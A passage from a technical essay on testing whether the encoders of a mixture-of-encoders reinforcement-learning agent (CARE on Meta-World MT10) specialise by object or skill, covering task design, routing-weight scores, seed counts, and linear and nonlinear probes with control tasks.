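### Tasks in which objects and skills vary separately

Better labels and data can't separate an object from a skill if the two always appear together in the tasks. Suppose an encoder has a high routing weight on "press a button" and a low one on every other task. It could be specialised in buttons, in pressing or in that one task, and no measurement on MT10 could show which, because the button and pressing both appear only in that task.

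The table sorts the MT10 tasks, in the version that Sodhani and colleagues used, by the object the robot has to move. The tenth task, reaching a goal position, has no such object.

| Object | Skills it occurs with | Do these skills occur with other objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer | open, close | yes, both |
| Window | open, close | yes, both |
| Puck | push, pick and place | no |
| Door | open | yes |
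| Button | press | no |
| Peg | insert | no |

Because the drawer and the window also have opening tasks, we can distinguish a door encoder from an opening encoder, but not from an encoder for the single task "open a door". An encoder that serves both puck tasks is clearly not specialised in a single task, but it could be specialised in moving loose things to a marked spot rather than in the puck itself.

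Only the drawer and the window occur with the same two skills, so their four tasks form a complete two-by-two design, in which each object occurs with each skill. The original MT10 has "open box" instead of "close window", which leaves the design incomplete.

Let $a_{DO}$, $a_{DC}$, $a_{WO}$ and $a_{WC}$ be one encoder's average routing weights on drawer-open, drawer-close, window-open and window-close. The object effect is its average weight on the drawer tasks minus that on the window tasks:

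$$\text{object effect} = \frac{a_{DO}+a_{DC}}{2} - \frac{a_{WO}+a_{WC}}{2}$$

The skill effect compares opening with closing in the same way:

$$\text{skill effect} = \frac{a_{DO}+a_{WO}}{2} - \frac{a_{DC}+a_{WC}}{2}$$

A third quantity, the difference of differences, measures whether the gap between opening and closing depends on the object. Statisticians call this an interaction:

$$\text{difference of differences} = (a_{DO}-a_{DC}) - (a_{WO}-a_{WC})$$

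Here are four encoders with invented weights, each from a different imaginary agent.

| Invented encoder | Drawer-open | Drawer-close | Window-open | Window-close | Object effect | Skill effect | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

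Encoder A specialises in drawers and encoder B in opening. Encoder C specialises in the single task "open a drawer", and its weight on closing the drawer is no higher than on the window tasks. Its object effect of 0.3 alone would make it look like a weak drawer encoder, so the difference of differences, here 0.6, is needed to identify it. Encoder D has the same object and skill effects as C, but it responds to both drawers and opening, and its weight is highest on opening a drawer.

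The same formulas work for other measurements. For a claim about the agent's use of the encoder, one would replace the weights with the drop in success rate on each task when the encoder is switched off.

The way CARE computes its weights causes three complications. First, the weights in each task add up to 1, so each effect adds up to 0 across an agent's encoders. If an agent has only two encoders and one has an object effect of 0.6, the other must have −0.6, so reporting "a drawer encoder and a window encoder" would count one finding twice.

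Second, the softmax can create a difference of differences even when the object and the skill contribute independently to an encoder's score. Suppose an agent has two encoders, and the second always gets a score of 0. The first starts from −3 and gets 2 points if the object is a drawer and 2 points if the skill is opening. Its weight is then 0.73 when both are true, 0.27 when only one is, and 0.05 when neither is, which gives a difference of differences of 0.24. Repeating the calculation on the logarithm of the ratio between the two encoders' weights solves this, because that logarithm equals the difference between their scores. The difference of differences then disappears in this example, but it would remain for a task specialist like encoder C.

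Third, the wording of the task descriptions can distort the results. Sodhani and colleagues describe the four tasks as "Open a drawer", "Push and close a drawer", "Push and open a window" and "Push and close a window". The word "push" occurs in all but the first. An encoder that responded only to this word might have weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, which gives object and skill effects of −0.3 and a difference of differences of −0.6. It would look like an encoder for every task except opening drawers. Removing "push" from the descriptions before training a new agent for this test would avoid the problem.

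The verb "open" also covers two movements here. The robot pulls the drawer to open it and pushes to close it, while the window slides sideways in both tasks. An encoder for pulling would therefore have a high weight only on opening the drawer, and on these four tasks it would look the same as encoder C, the single-task specialist.

A larger design would take little extra work. Meta-World has a task for closing a door, and the version that McLean and colleagues released lets users choose any list of tasks as a training set. Adding the door-closing task to MT10 gives three objects with two skills each. It would also help to identify an encoder for sliding things, which should have high weights on the drawer and window tasks and low weights on both door tasks, because the door swings on a hinge. But the encoders of an agent trained on eleven tasks may specialise differently from those of an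 agent trained on ten, so the result might not apply to the published agent.

The CompoSuite benchmark goes much further, combining four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives into 256 tasks, according to *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025). Each object therefore occurs in 64 tasks, and each object-objective pair in 16. However, the objects (a box, a dumbbell, a plate and a hollow box) are all loose things to pick up or push, so an agent may have less reason to distinguish between them than between a drawer and a window.

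### How many training runs, and which encoder is which

Testing a claim about one trained agent requires only that agent, but testing a claim about CARE as a method requires several training runs with different random seeds, because the encoders might specialise by object in one run and by skill in another. Recording more frames from the same agent wouldn't reveal this variation.

A success rate from a single run can be misleading. Sodhani and colleagues measured 61% on MT10 for a version of SAC with separate output layers for each task, whereas the original Meta-World paper had reported 88% from one seed.

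At least three runs are needed to distinguish object specialisation from chance at the 5% level. Suppose that in each run some encoder takes over exactly two of the four drawer and window tasks. There are six possible pairs, and two of them (both drawer tasks, or both window tasks) look like object specialisation. If the pairs were random, a run would therefore show this pattern one time in three. The probability that three runs out of three would show it by chance is 1/27, or about 4%. With ten runs, at least seven would have to show it for the probability to fall below 5%.

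Weaker specialisation takes more runs to detect. If the object effect averages 0.3 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a standard t-test needs about 10 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. If the average is only 0.15, the test needs about 34. McLean and colleagues, who use ten seeds, report that an MT10 experiment takes about six hours on one A100 graphics processor. At six hours per run, 34 runs would take about 200 hours, which many laboratories can afford.

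Another problem is that averaging over runs can hide specialisation, because the encoders are numbered arbitrarily. All encoders start as random networks of the same design, and swapping two of them along with their weights does not change the agent's behaviour. The drawer specialist may therefore be encoder 2 in one run and encoder 5 in the next. If every run of a six-encoder agent had a perfect drawer specialist at a random position, encoder 2's average weight would tend towards 1/6 on every task.

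Averaging across runs therefore requires matching their encoders first. An encoder's profile is the list of its weights on all ten tasks. One run serves as the reference, and the encoders in every other run are each paired with a different reference encoder, in the way that minimises the total difference between paired profiles. Six encoders allow only 720 pairings, so a computer can try them all.

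Matching has its own bias, though, because choosing the best of 720 pairings makes even unrelated runs look alike. Shuffling the task names separately in each run and matching again shows how much of the similarity comes from this bias. The real runs should agree clearly better than the shuffled ones.

For the drawer question, you can avoid matching altogether by picking the encoder with the highest weight on closing the drawer in each run. You then compare its weight on opening the drawer, which shares the object, with its weight on closing the window, which shares the skill. Neither weight was used to pick the encoder, so the selection can't explain a consistent difference between them across runs.

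## Measuring which encoder is used for which object or task

A log of an agent's routing weights is enough to check a claim about routing, once it is summarised in a table with a row for each task and a column for each encoder. The entry $A_{rm}$ is the average weight that encoder $m$ gets over the steps of task $r$. If the agent picks a single encoder at each step, $A_{rm}$ is the share of steps at which it picks encoder $m$. Each row adds up to 1 in both cases. Averaging the rows of tasks that share an object, such as opening and closing the drawer, gives a table by object.

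If the weights stay fixed within a task, as in CARE's published code, a single step per task is enough to fill in the table. If they can change, as under the printed rule, an average can be misleading. Suppose an encoder has a weight of 1 while the gripper approaches the drawer and 0 while it pulls. If the two phases are equally long, its average is 0.5, the same as for an encoder whose weight is always 0.5. Giving each phase its own row would distinguish the two encoders. If episodes continue after the agent has finished the task, the average also includes steps where the arm is standing still.

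A row shows how a task divides its weight among the encoders, and a column shows how an encoder's use divides among the tasks. An encoder can be used mostly for one object and still have little weight in that object's tasks. Suppose an encoder has a weight of 0.10 on drawers and 0.01 on each of two other objects. It gets 83% of its use from drawers, but calling it "the drawer encoder" would be misleading because the drawer tasks give 90% of their weight to other encoders.

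Papers often print the table as a heatmap and let readers judge it by eye. This stops working as the number of experts grows. *HiMoE-VLA* (2025) describes a robot policy with 32 experts but shows a heatmap from a smaller 8-expert version, because the rows of the full-size heatmap would look alike. The paper argues from two training losses that the full-size policy routes in a similar way, but one of these losses only shows that the policy uses its experts about equally. A numerical score avoids the problem with heatmaps, since one can compute it for a table of any size.

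### Scoring the table

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie proposed five such scores, for which 0 is the best value. All five are defined for $R$ tasks and $R$ encoders. All but the last also assume that the tasks are equally frequent, so encoder $m$'s share of the total use is $p(m) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r A_{rm}$.

Two of the scores measure collapse, in which some encoders are hardly used and others cover everything. Collapse-Worst looks only at the least used encoder:

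$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

Collapse-Avg takes all neglected encoders into account. One can compute it by adding up how far each falls short of an equal share:

$$C_A = \frac{R}{R-1} \sum_m \max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{R} - p(m)\right)$$

If three encoders have shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, $C_W$ is 0.7 and $C_A$ only 0.35, because just one encoder is neglected.

The other three scores measure specialisation. Alignment is the distance from the table to the nearest one-to-one assignment, in which each task gives all its weight to an encoder of its own:

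$$s_d = \min_{P} d(A, P)$$

Here $P$ runs over all one-to-one assignments, and $d$ is the sum of absolute differences divided by $2R$. This is the average share of weight that goes to the "wrong" encoder. There are $R!$ assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

Inverse mutual information measures how little the task reveals about which encoder is in use:

$$S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R} \sum_{r,m} p(m,r) \log \frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}, \qquad p(m,r) = \frac{A_{rm}}{R}$$

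Adaptation measures whether the use of the encoders follows changes in how often each task occurs. One draws random task frequencies $p(r)$, computes the resulting use of each encoder, $q(m) = \sum_r p(r) A_{rm}$, sorts both lists from smallest to largest, and adds up the differences. The score is the average over many draws:

$$S_A = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_i \left|p(\hat r_i) - q(\hat m_i)\right|\right]$$

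For example, a table for three objects and three encoders might have 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else. Each encoder's overall share is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 1/3, so there is no collapse. Each diagonal entry is 2.4 times the encoder's overall share, and each other entry is 0.3 times. The mutual information is therefore 0.8 × ln 2.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.3 = 0.46. Dividing by ln 3 gives 0.42, so the inverse mutual information is 0.58.

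The table below compares this case with three others. Its last column uses a single draw for adaptation, with frequencies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Weights of the three objects | Collapse-Avg | Collapse-Worst | Alignment | Inverse mutual information | Adaptation (one draw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on the diagonal, 0.1 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Every row is 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.40 |
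| Every row is 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Objects 1 and 2 use only encoder 1, object 3 only encoder 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

An agent can have low collapse without specialising. In the third case, the agent gives every encoder the same weight on everything and has no collapse. The fourth case has the worst possible Collapse-Worst score, but its inverse mutual information is better than in the first case. If objects 1 and 2 are the drawer and the window, encoder 1 may handle objects that slide, which would be a sensible and easily interpreted division. It still scores poorly on the collapse measures, because they are based on the assumption that each object should have its own encoder.

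Inverse mutual information can also make specialisation look weaker than it is. In the first case, every object clearly has its own encoder, but the score of 0.58 sounds poor. With 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, each object still has a different main encoder, with twice the value of any other, but the score is 0.95. It is therefore best to publish the table along with the score.

CARE doesn't quite fit the assumptions, because on MT10 it has ten tasks and six encoders, so no one-to-one assignment exists. Mittal and colleagues leave such cases to future work, but mutual information works for a table of any shape if one divides it by the logarithm of the smaller dimension. If four of the six encoders each handled two whole tasks and the other two handled one each, the inverse mutual information would be 0.02, which is close enough to perfect. A table of objects against encoders is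 square, because the CARE version of MT10 has six objects once the reaching task is left out. Three of these objects occur in two tasks and three in one, so the rows need equal weight for the scores to apply.

What a score measures depends on how the tasks are grouped into rows. Suppose an agent has two encoders and, across the four drawer and window tasks, gives one of them 0.9 whenever the object is a drawer and the other 0.9 whenever it is a window. The inverse mutual information is 0.47 when the tasks are grouped by object and 1 when they are grouped by skill (opening or closing). Comparing the two groupings tests for object specialisation in the whole agent, just as comparing the object and skill effects does for a single encoder.

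Scores also need a chance level, because a short log can make an encoder look more selective than it is. Herbst and colleagues compared the kinds of text each language-model expert received with the average for its layer. They then simulated an expert that received the same amount of text at random, to see how large a difference chance would produce. For an agent whose weights vary from step to step, the simulation should reassign whole episodes, because steps from the same episode resemble each other.

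### What training finds when the right division is known

In a real agent, nobody knows which division of labour would be best. Mittal and colleagues therefore made up problems for which they did know. In the simplest, the network receives two random numbers and the name of a rule, and each rule prescribes a different weighted sum of the two numbers. A network with one module (their word for an expert) per rule could solve this perfectly by giving each module one rule. They trained about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules, in versions based on plain, attention and recurrent networks. The models were of four types:

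- *Monolithic*: one large network that receives the numbers and the rule.
- *Modular*: each module reads both and produces an output and a score, and the scores determine the weights.
- *Modular-op*: as above, except that the weights depend only on the rule.
- *GT-Modular*: the experimenters assign each rule to its own module.

GT-Modular performed best in most of the comparisons, so perfect specialisation helped, especially when there were many rules. Modular and Modular-op, which had to learn their own routing, rarely came close to it. Both suffered from collapse and poor specialisation, which got worse as the number of rules grew. Modular-op did slightly better than Modular. The Modular models beat the Monolithic ones, though often by a small margin, and the Monolithic models sometimes did better when there were only a few rules. The models with learned routing could represent the perfect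 division, so the problem was in their training.

CARE as described in its paper resembles the Modular type, because its weights depend on both the state and the task. CARE as coded resembles Modular-op. In the experiment, every module of both types receives the current rule as input, so a single module can learn several rules and switch between them. CARE's encoders don't receive the task, which should make it harder for one encoder to handle every task. But CARE's policy does receive the task and can compensate for encoders that fail to specialise.

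The results are a good reason not to assume that CARE's encoders specialise just because they could, but they don't show that the encoders failed to specialise. The models tested learned from correct answers instead of rewards, with untuned settings. The rules they had to learn were also unrelated, whereas opening a drawer and opening a window have something in common.

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) supports the same conclusion for transformers, the type of network behind language models. It compares three ways of training them. Ordinary training produced diffuse routing with no clear match between tasks and experts, and so did training with a load-balancing loss, which penalises using the experts unequally. A loss that explicitly rewarded sending each task to its own expert produced a clear match. All three reached similar accuracy, so accuracy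 gave little indication of how the network had divided the tasks.

### Routing in agents and robots

*WiSDoM* (Temiz, Salehi and Erol-Kantarci, 2026) includes a table of this kind for an agent that learned from recorded episodes. The agent decides which base stations in a mobile network serve which phones. Its 36 tasks differ in the number of stations and phones, how fast the phones move, and how the stations divide their capacity. The researchers sorted the tasks into six groups whose gradients agreed and trained one expert on each group. They then froze the experts and trained a router to choose among them without telling it the task.

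The study is unusually informative because each expert has a known speciality. If the router had followed these specialities, each group would mainly use the expert trained on it. Only experts 0 and 5 clearly fitted this pattern. Expert 0 served mostly small networks, and expert 5 served larger ones and those with fast-moving phones. Experts 1, 3 and 4 were each used about equally by all groups, despite having trained on only one, and expert 2 was seldom used. An expert's training data were therefore a poor guide to where the router would use it.

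Temiz and colleagues report no collapse and credit the load-balancing loss, but they don't give a collapse score, and "seldom used" is imprecise. In a set of six, an expert with 5% of the total use would already produce a Collapse-Worst of 0.7. The load-balancing loss also makes the finding about generalists harder to interpret, because it pushes the router towards equal use.

Another weakness of their table is that it averages over six layers, each with its own router. The routing patterns differed between layers, so an expert that looks like a generalist on average could be selective within each layer. Shah and colleagues avoided this in their robot policies by making one routing decision for all layers. CARE has only one mixture, so it doesn't have this problem.

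In robots, the rows of the table can be phases of a movement. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Need Not Monopolize*, plotted how much of the computation each expert of a robot policy handled in each video frame. In two different tasks, one expert's share rose when the arm positioned itself at a target and when the gripper let go. This is consistent with a reusable skill, but the evidence for that expert comes from only three plotted episodes, two of them of the same task.

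Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a better test, comparing the routing with human judgement. Their agent is a language model that carries out household tasks, such as heating or cleaning an object, in a text-based simulation. It has four experts, which the researchers describe as exploring, manipulating, navigating and recovering from errors. Three people marked the phases in 50 episodes, and the router's phases matched their labels on 87% of steps. The people agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Unlike kappa, the 87% is not corrected for chance agreement. If one phase took up 60% of steps, a router that always chose that phase would score 60%.

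The length of the phases is weaker evidence, because it results partly from a training penalty on switching between experts. The agent switched about 8 times per episode and succeeded in 93.8% of tasks. A version that could choose a new expert for every word fragment changed experts during 45 steps per episode and succeeded in 85.7%. One that chose an expert largely from the first observation switched 3 times and succeeded in 88.5%. The comparison suggests that routing by phase suits this agent.

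Yang and colleagues also found two kinds of failure. When they removed the loss that balances the experts' use, the router collapsed. When they removed a loss that keeps the experts' behaviour different, the experts became too similar. A table of use can reveal the first failure but not the second, because two identical encoders would get ideal scores if one were used for drawers and the other for windows.

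A router's collapse onto one expert does not always lower performance. Shen and colleagues found that a robot policy whose router had collapsed in this way succeeded in 94.9% of test episodes, slightly more than the 94.2% of the original policy without experts. They suspect that the router still helped by scaling the output of the one remaining expert.

### Encoders with several unrelated jobs

A drawer encoder might also serve tasks that have nothing to do with drawers. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that experts in language models normally cover unrelated topics. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them by meaning into about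 50 clusters. If an expert had a single topic, all 20 features would fall into one cluster. In the two models they examined, the features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for random features, so the experts' topics were a little more related than chance. One expert responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

This conflicts with the results of Herbst and colleagues, who described most experts in one sentence each and used those sentences to predict when an expert would be active, with F1 scores above 0.8. When Lasy and colleagues repeated the method, it scored 0.38 and 0.31 on their two models. Their own method, which describes several topics per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60. Much of the gap comes from differences in how the two studies tested the descriptions. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive examples,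 so always answering "active" would score 0.67. In the later test, only 15% of the examples were active, so the same answer would score 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also picked examples in which the expert was most active. Both results could therefore be right if an expert has one main function and many minor ones.

Lasy and colleagues' explanation applies only partly to agents like CARE. It starts from language having far more topics than a model has experts, so topics have to share experts. On MT10, CARE has as many encoders as there are objects, so little sharing is necessary. On MT50, an encoder would serve five tasks on average if each task relied on one encoder.

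They then offer two reasons why the topics that share an expert should be unrelated. One is that unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they interfere less with each other. In Meta-World no two tasks ever occur in the same episode, related or not, so this reason doesn't favour combining a drawer task with a peg task over combining it with a window task. The other reason is that load balancing forces the router to spread similar text over many experts, but CARE has no load-balancing loss. It is therefore an open question whether CARE's encoders would combine unrelated tasks.

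The way of testing a label does carry over. A high weight for encoder 2 on both drawer tasks isn't enough to justify the label "drawers", because the encoder may have an equally high weight on inserting the peg. The label implies a high weight on two tasks of MT10 and a low one on the other eight, and one can score all ten predictions. The score needs a baseline here too, because predicting a high weight on every task would give an F1 score of 0.33 if the label were correct.

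### From weights to contributions

Everything so far concerns weights, but an encoder's contribution to the sum also depends on the size of its output. In the hypothetical drawer agent, one encoder had a high weight but contributed little because its output was close to zero. An encoder with a small weight can also dominate the sum if its output is large enough.

CARE's printed rule does not prevent this, even though it computes the weights from the outputs. In the earlier example of a drawer task with the context (1, 0), encoder 1 had the output (2, 0) and a weight of 0.88, and encoder 2 had the output (0, 2) and a weight of 0.12. If encoder 2 had the output (0, 20) instead, its dot product with the context would still be 0, so the weights would stay the same. But encoder 1 would contribute a vector of length 0.88 × 2 = 1.8, and encoder 2 one of length 0.12 × 20 = 2.4. The table of use would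 show encoder 1 as the main encoder for the drawer task, although encoder 2 would contribute more to the next layer's input.

The remedy is a second table that replaces the average weight with the average of the product $a_j \lVert z_j \rVert$. After dividing each row by its total, we can compute the same scores as before. Herbst and colleagues ranked their examples by this product. In the tests by Lasy and colleagues, texts chosen this way led to worse descriptions than texts chosen by the router's scores alone (0.38 against 0.42 on one model). But the descriptions were used to predict which expert the router would choose, and the router's own scores are better suited to that, so this result isn't an argument against the product.

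Some policies also separate choosing an expert from weighting it. In the robot policy of Shen and colleagues, a router selects the experts and a separate component adjusts the weight of each selected expert. They added this component so that the load-balancing loss could even out the selections without also evening out the experts' influence. A log of selections from such a policy does not show the experts' weights or contributions.

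Vector length is an imperfect measure of an encoder's influence, because two encoders can produce long vectors that point in opposite directions and largely cancel out. An encoder can also output the same long vector at every step, which gives the policy no information about where the drawer is. To separate this constant part from the part that responds to the state, one can subtract each encoder's average contribution to a task and measure how much the rest varies from step to step. Even a contribution that varies a great deal may have no effect on the agent's actions, because the later layers may not use it. Testing for an effect requires removing the encoder and observing what the agent does.

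## Reading objects out of each encoder with probes

Routing weights and output lengths show how much an encoder adds to the mixture, but not what its output contains. To check whether encoder 2 carries the drawer's position, we can fit a probe that predicts the position from the output $z_2$. Repeating this for the other encoders and object variables gives a table with a row for each encoder and a column for each variable.

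The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent and run all its encoders on the same labelled frames, including the encoders that get little weight on the task.
2. For each encoder $j$ and each variable $y$, such as the sideways position of the drawer's handle, fit a linear model $\hat y = w \cdot z_j + b$ to the training episodes. A penalty on large entries of $w$ (ridge regression) limits overfitting.
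3. Predict $y$ in the held-out episodes and compute $R^2 = 1 - \sum (y - \hat y)^2 / \sum (y - \bar y)^2$, where $\bar y$ is the average of $y$.
4. Enter the result in row $j$ and the column for $y$.

An $R^2$ of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. On held-out data, the score is negative if the probe does worse than that. If the handle never moves, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

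Each score should come from a single task. Suppose the average sideways position is −0.1 for the drawer's handle and 0.1 for the puck, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each task. Over both tasks together, a probe that only told the tasks apart would reach an $R^2$ of 0.96 for "position of the first object", with no information about where the object is within either task.

### The annotated Atari benchmark

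Anand and colleagues turned this procedure into a benchmark. Their labels, taken from game memory, cover 308 variables in 22 Atari games, from 5 in Pitfall to 41 in Asteroids. The variables include the positions of the player, small objects such as balls and missiles, and larger objects, as well as scores, clocks and details such as which bricks are left in Breakout.

All the encoders in the comparison share one convolutional design, which turns a single frame into 256 numbers. Each variable is one byte of memory, so the probe is a linear classifier that picks one of 256 possible values. Each probe had 35,000 frames for training, 5,000 for deciding when to stop and 10,000 for testing. The score is F1, and even a prediction that is one pixel off counts as an error.

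On frames from an agent that acted at random, the average scores were:

| Encoder | All variables | Small objects | Player's position | Scores, clocks and lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Trained to compress and rebuild the frame | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
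| CPC, trained to recognise later frames | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| ST-DIM, their own method | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The untrained network's filters are random, but their output still changes when something on the screen moves, and a linear probe can use that. In the game Hero, this network scores 0.75, more than twice ST-DIM's score in Riverraid (0.36). A score of 0.7 may therefore not reflect any learning, and only the gain over an untrained encoder of the same design is evidence of it. ST-DIM gains 0.24 on average, or 63% of the 0.38 gain from training on the labels. The encoder trained to reconstruct frames gains nothing.

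None of these encoders ever chose an action, but in an appendix Anand and colleagues probed agents trained to play by reinforcement learning. On the same frames, the agents' encoders scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.38 for untrained encoders. The trained encoders scored lower in 20 of the 22 games, the same in Asteroids, and much higher in Tennis (0.66 against 0.25). The Pong agent won its games 21–0, yet its encoder scored 0.09. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

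One possible explanation is that the probes were trained to predict the wrong quantities. In these agents a single linear layer turns the representation into action preferences, so the encoder only needs to represent what determines the action. In Pong that could be the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. If the representation contained only this difference, and the two heights varied independently with equal variance, a linear probe would get an $R^2$ of 1 for the difference but only 0.5 for either height. A probe table for an agent should therefore also include relative positions, such as the distance between the drawer's handle and its goal.

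The scores in the other rows also vary with the test conditions, as the untrained one does, so "full supervision" is a ceiling only for the conditions under which it was measured. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) ran the benchmark on 20 games with 40% of each frame hidden by noise. Training on the labels then scored only 0.33, and ST-DIM fell from 0.70 to 0.34. A version of ST-DIM also trained on masked frames reached 0.64.

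### Boxing: specialists that nobody planned

Anand and colleagues broke the probe scores down by variable for one game, Boxing. The screen shows two boxers from above, their points and a clock.

| Variable | CPC | Pixel prediction | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Player's score | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Player's position (horizontal, vertical) | 0.19, 0.04 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.56, 0.37 |
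| Opponent's position (horizontal, vertical) | 0.15, 0.04 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.38 |

Each encoder became partly specialised as a side effect of its training objective. CPC trains an encoder to pick out the representation of a later frame from those of other frames. In Boxing, the clock alone is enough to do this, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to represent the boxers. Pixel prediction favours the boxers over the clock, because they cover many more pixels than its digits do.

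The comparison also shows that an encoder can score highest on an object without specialising in it. ST-DIM has the highest score for the clock, but it isn't a clock specialist, because it scores about as well as pixel prediction on the boxers. CPC comes closer, because it captures little about where the boxers are. But its scores for the points on the display are also fairly high (0.56 for the player's and 0.59 for the opponent's), so it specialises in the numbers on the screen rather than in the clock alone. The breakdown doesn't include an untrained encoder, but an untrained one averages 0.19 on Boxing as a whole, so training may not have improved CPC's results for the boxers' positions.

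These encoders come from separate training runs with different objectives. In CARE, all encoders share one objective and one input, which gives them less cause to differ.

### When every encoder passes

A probe can also succeed because the variable is easy to read from the observation. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games, and ran the same probes on raw pixels. In Breakout, the pixels alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the paddle, so the networks' near-perfect scores there are not evidence that they learned to represent it. For the ball's horizontal position, however, the pixels gave −1.31, IRIS 0.85 and DIAMOND 0.81. A raw-pixel baseline is necessary as well as an untrained-network one, because the untrained networks scored below zero even on the paddle, and a comparison with them alone would have credited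 training with information already available in the pixels.

For CARE on Meta-World, the raw-input baseline is exactly 1 for every position, because the positions are the input. No encoder can beat that, and all six can equal it without any training. For example, if an encoder multiplied the 12 input numbers by a random matrix to get 50 output numbers, a linear probe could almost certainly recover all 12.

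Real encoders have nonlinear layers, but these need not lose much information. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two known quantities through a fixed random transformation and then an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly.

If a probe can recover the drawer's position from encoder 2 of a CARE agent, it can probably recover it from the other five encoders too. Low probe scores are the informative ones, because they show that an encoder has discarded a variable from its input, or at least put it into a form from which the probe cannot recover it.

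How well a probe recovers an object's state depends partly on the type of probe. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* applied a lossless nonlinear transformation to the true state of a simulated cart and pole. Linear probes then did poorly, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, stayed at an $R^2$ of 1. Zhang found a similar gap in a trained network, DIAMOND. From one late layer, a linear probe predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of −0.27, and a nonlinear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.91.

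CARE's policy is nonlinear and could use information encoded linearly or nonlinearly, which is a reason to run both linear and nonlinear probes. If neither probe can recover a variable, the encoder has probably dropped it. If only the nonlinear probe can, the variable is still there, but the probe does some of the processing needed to extract it, and a powerful enough probe could do nearly all of that processing.

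### Control tasks

Control tasks are meant to show how much a probe learns by itself, rather than reads from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for language models, where researchers had been using probes to show that representations contain grammar. One such probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

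| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is hardly better than the linear one on real labels but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that the representation encodes grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Probes on the language model's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Selectivity could reverse the ranking of two agent encoders in the same way.

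Frames from a robot task don't recur the way words do, so they need a different control. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of networks that process sequences, swaps labels between whole sequences, so each series of labels stays intact but is paired with the wrong input. On a task about odd and even counts, the probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy with swapped labels, which is chance, and at least 99.97% with the correct ones.

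This version suits the drawer well. The handle moves in much the same way in every successful episode, so a probe could predict its position from how far along the episode is. Swapping labels between whole episodes preserves this pattern, so a probe that relies on it will also do well on the wrong labels.

It does not measure memorisation, however, because memorised labels are useless in new episodes. One could measure memorisation by assigning a random number to each of the 50 goal locations in a Meta-World task and testing whether a probe can predict the number in new episodes with the same locations. If it can, high scores on real positions are convincing only for locations that the probe was not trained on.

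The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% on random labels, only 20 points less than on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure, it would be the least selective probe in the paper, but another test there suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the measure's assumption that a representation contains nothing that could help with random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to somebody who already has the representations. A complicated probe makes the message longer, which penalises memorising, and the method does not depend on tuning the probe's settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

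### How much of the encoder is about the object?

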